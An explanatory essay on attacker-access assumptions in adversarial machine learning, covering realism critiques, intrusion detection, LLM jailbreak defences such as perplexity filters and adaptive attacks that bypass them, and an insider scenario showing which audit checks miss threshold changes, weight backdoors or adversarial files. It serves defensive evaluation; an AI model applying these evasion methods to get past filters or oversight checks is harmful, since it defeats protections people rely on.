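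Carlini and Wagner call complete read access "a conservative and realistic assumption". The worst-case argument supports calling it conservative. They call it realistic because outsiders can attack through a substitute model. This is good evidence that secrecy doesn't keep outsiders from fooling a model, but weaker evidence that they can do as well as someone with the weights, since transferred examples usually need larger changes to the input.

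### The realism critique

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and couldn't find a compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will accept the cropping. Malware authors can rewrite their programs freely.

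These examples mostly challenge the limit on how much the attacker can change the input, not the assumption that the attacker can read the model. Gilmer and colleagues do question that assumption in some settings. For instance, a social media site might ban a user after one prohibited upload, so an attacker limited to a few queries could be more realistic.

Gilmer et al. also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered images, so this attack would need about 16 images on average. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which makes the attack easier. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, takes a different view in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and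 repeat them, and whether other models share them.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, agrees that tests with small perturbations are mainly tools for basic research and don't model real security problems. In his example, a defended ImageNet network was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of its inputs were adversarial. Even that figure assumes attackers follow the rules of the test and use no stronger attack than the one tested.

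Carlini and colleagues reply that security is only one reason to study adversarial examples, and that another is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attack that searches for it might find it. Read access helps with that search, whether or not a real attacker would have it. The realism critique therefore applies mainly to papers that present robustness to small input changes as security for a product.

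### Attackers with less access

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting where even query access can be unrealistic. An intrusion detection system watches a network's traffic for signs of an attack. In the paper's scenario, the attacker already controls one computer on the network and wants to stay unnoticed. The paper examines how much power this attacker would have over the training data, the choice of features, the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the traffic itself.

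The detector usually runs on a well-protected machine that few other machines can contact. Its alerts go to security staff, so the attacker may never learn how it classified their traffic. Every query also creates suspicious traffic that another system might detect. The attacker may get feedback if the detector automatically blocks what it flags, or if they can buy the same commercial product and experiment with it.

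The attacker's control over inputs is limited too. In many studies, the attack changes a feature directly, such as the duration of a connection. A real attacker has to produce that change by altering the malware, for instance by adding delays, and the result must still be valid traffic, such as TCP packets no larger than 64 kilobytes. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and can't reach the training data.

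Their feasibility ratings come from reasoning about how companies normally run these systems, not from counting attacks. They help in deciding which risks to address first, but they don't make a defence robust against someone who does obtain the model. Access can also change while a system is in use, for instance if a supplier's files leak.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) propose focusing on more limited attackers for language models, who can't see the weights or important parts of the defence. They call robustness to full read access an "aspirational goal". They would also limit the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change to the input, because an adversarial prompt can work even if a person would notice that it looks odd. The attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations, and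 they estimate that such attacks need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

One of their defences blocks prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. It stopped nearly all the gibberish strings that the standard attack produced. Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the filter and had the attack search for more natural text. With the strongest preference for natural text that still left the attack effective, only about 20% of the strings passed a version of the filter that checks short stretches of text. The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

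The result may depend more on the search methods of 2023 than on the filter. A person can write a fluent jailbreak with low perplexity, and the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study broke twelve other language-model defences, mostly without reading the model. Hiding the weights therefore justifies less confidence than Jain and colleagues' proposal might suggest.

Their use of a computing budget raises a separate disagreement. Athalye and colleagues give a defence no credit for slowing an attack, whereas Jain and colleagues value defences that greatly increase the computation an attacker needs. The two positions are compatible if papers report separately whether adversarial examples exist and how much computation it takes to find them. A tenfold slowdown might matter to an attacker whose attack already takes several days, but hardly matters if the attack takes one second.

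### What failing a white-box test implies

If an attacker with read access finds adversarial examples within the stated budget, those examples also work against an identical deployed model whose weights are hidden. The developer can no longer claim robustness within that budget, and anyone who later obtains the weights can repeat the attack. Athalye and Carlini report that, in their experience, defences that fail against attackers with read access tend to fail against black-box attackers too.

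The failure doesn't show that every outsider can find the examples, because an outsider may need more queries than the service allows, or a change so large that someone notices it. A detector may still be worth using if it stops unsophisticated attackers with little overhead. But the developer has to test that narrower claim with outsiders who know about the defence, and has to say that the claim depends on keeping the weights secret.

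### The objection that write access makes perturbations pointless

Apruzzese and colleagues exclude attackers who can modify the detector. They argue that a rational attacker who controls the detection system could achieve all their goals more directly and reliably than with subtle adversarial attacks. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that someone with the weights of an open or leaked language model doesn't need adversarial prompts, because they can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

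The second argument works if the attacker wants answers from their own copy, but not if they want to influence a copy that someone else runs. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen model has write access to that copy but only query access to the company's original. The fine-tuning doesn't change the original, but the thief can use the stolen copy to search for prompts that might also work on the original.

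The argument about detectors assumes that an attacker who can change a model also has lasting control over everything around it. In practice, an insider may have only brief access, or may control the model but not the people who check it.

### A malware filter and three insiders

Suppose a company scans email attachments with a classifier that scores each file from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above 0.5. About 1,000 malicious attachments arrive each month, and the classifier misses about ten. An insider wants to get a malicious program past it.

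The first insider has a copy of the weights but can't change the filter, so the objection doesn't apply. They can add harmless content to the program until their copy gives it a score below 0.5, then send the program once. The filter's records contain no series of failed attempts, and one more missed file in a month is unremarkable. The copy remains useful after the insider leaves the company, at least until the company retrains the filter. A test with read access covers this threat, as long as the test allows every change that keeps the program working.

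The second insider can make one unlogged change but can't reverse it later. Raising the blocking threshold to 1 would let about 1,000 malicious files through each month instead of ten, and someone would probably notice. Adding one file to a list of approved attachments is less conspicuous but lets only that file through.

This insider can gain more by editing the weights to add a hidden trigger, so that any file containing a certain string gets a low score. The filter's results on other files hardly change, and the trigger keeps working after the insider's access ends, though the company can remove it by restoring a trusted copy of the weights. The objection holds if the insider needs to deliver only one file that afternoon and doesn't care about discovery, because approving the file or raising the threshold is simpler.

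The third insider has lasting control of the filter and its logs. They can let a file through whenever they like and then restore the normal settings. If nobody else checks the system, they have no use for a perturbation or a trigger, and the objection holds.

It weakens if an auditor has an independent copy of the original model. The table shows which of three checks would normally catch each method, assuming the insider can't interfere with the checks.

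| Method | Testing the filter with known malware | Checking the hash of the weights | Rescanning delivered files with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the threshold permanently | Caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Letting one file through | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Placing a trigger in the weights | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Sending an adversarial file to the unchanged filter | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

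The adversarial file passes all three checks because it also fools the original model. Even an insider who can change the filter may therefore prefer not to alter it. An adversarial file can also look like one of the filter's ordinary mistakes, whereas altered weights are evidence of tampering. Gilmer and colleagues mention that subtle attacks in general are easier to deny and can be used for longer before they are detected. Both benefits can matter to an insider with write access.

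A trigger is most useful to someone whose access will end, such as a contractor who trains the filter and then delivers it. The contractor can't switch off the filter after delivery, so the objection fails here too. The customer has no earlier version to compare the filter with, and might not find an undetectable backdoor even by reading the weights.

Robustness to perturbations is still not a defence against write access. A perfectly robust filter would stop the adversarial file in the last row of the table, but the insider could still use the other three methods. Stopping those requires controls on who can change the filter, and checks which those people cannot alter.

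### What a paper should state

*Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) clearly defines the attacker's access. Its classifiers detect the domain names that some malware generates to contact its operators. The attacker knows the whole system, including the weights, but has read-only access and can't flip bits in the model, poison its training data or influence its predictions except through the input. The paper sets no limit on how much the attacker may change a domain name, because ordinary users don't see these requests. A successful gradient attack would therefore count against the defence, but a backdoor would fall outside its claim.

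Labels such as "white-box" and "insider" don't give enough detail for this. To let readers judge its access assumption, a paper should state:

- which parts of the model, defence and training data the attacker can read, and how the defender would replace anything that must stay secret;
- how many queries the attacker can send, whether they see scores, labels or nothing, and what happens if someone notices the queries;
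- whether the attacker chooses the starting input, which changes to it they can make, and how much computation they can use;
- whether the defender can retrain after seeing an attack, which Goodfellow considers a much easier problem than committing to a defence first;
- whether the attacker can change the weights, training process or surrounding software, and if so, how much, for how long and under which later checks;
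- a real system that such an attacker might plausibly target, or an explicit statement that the test measures worst-case behaviour and makes no claim about a product's security.
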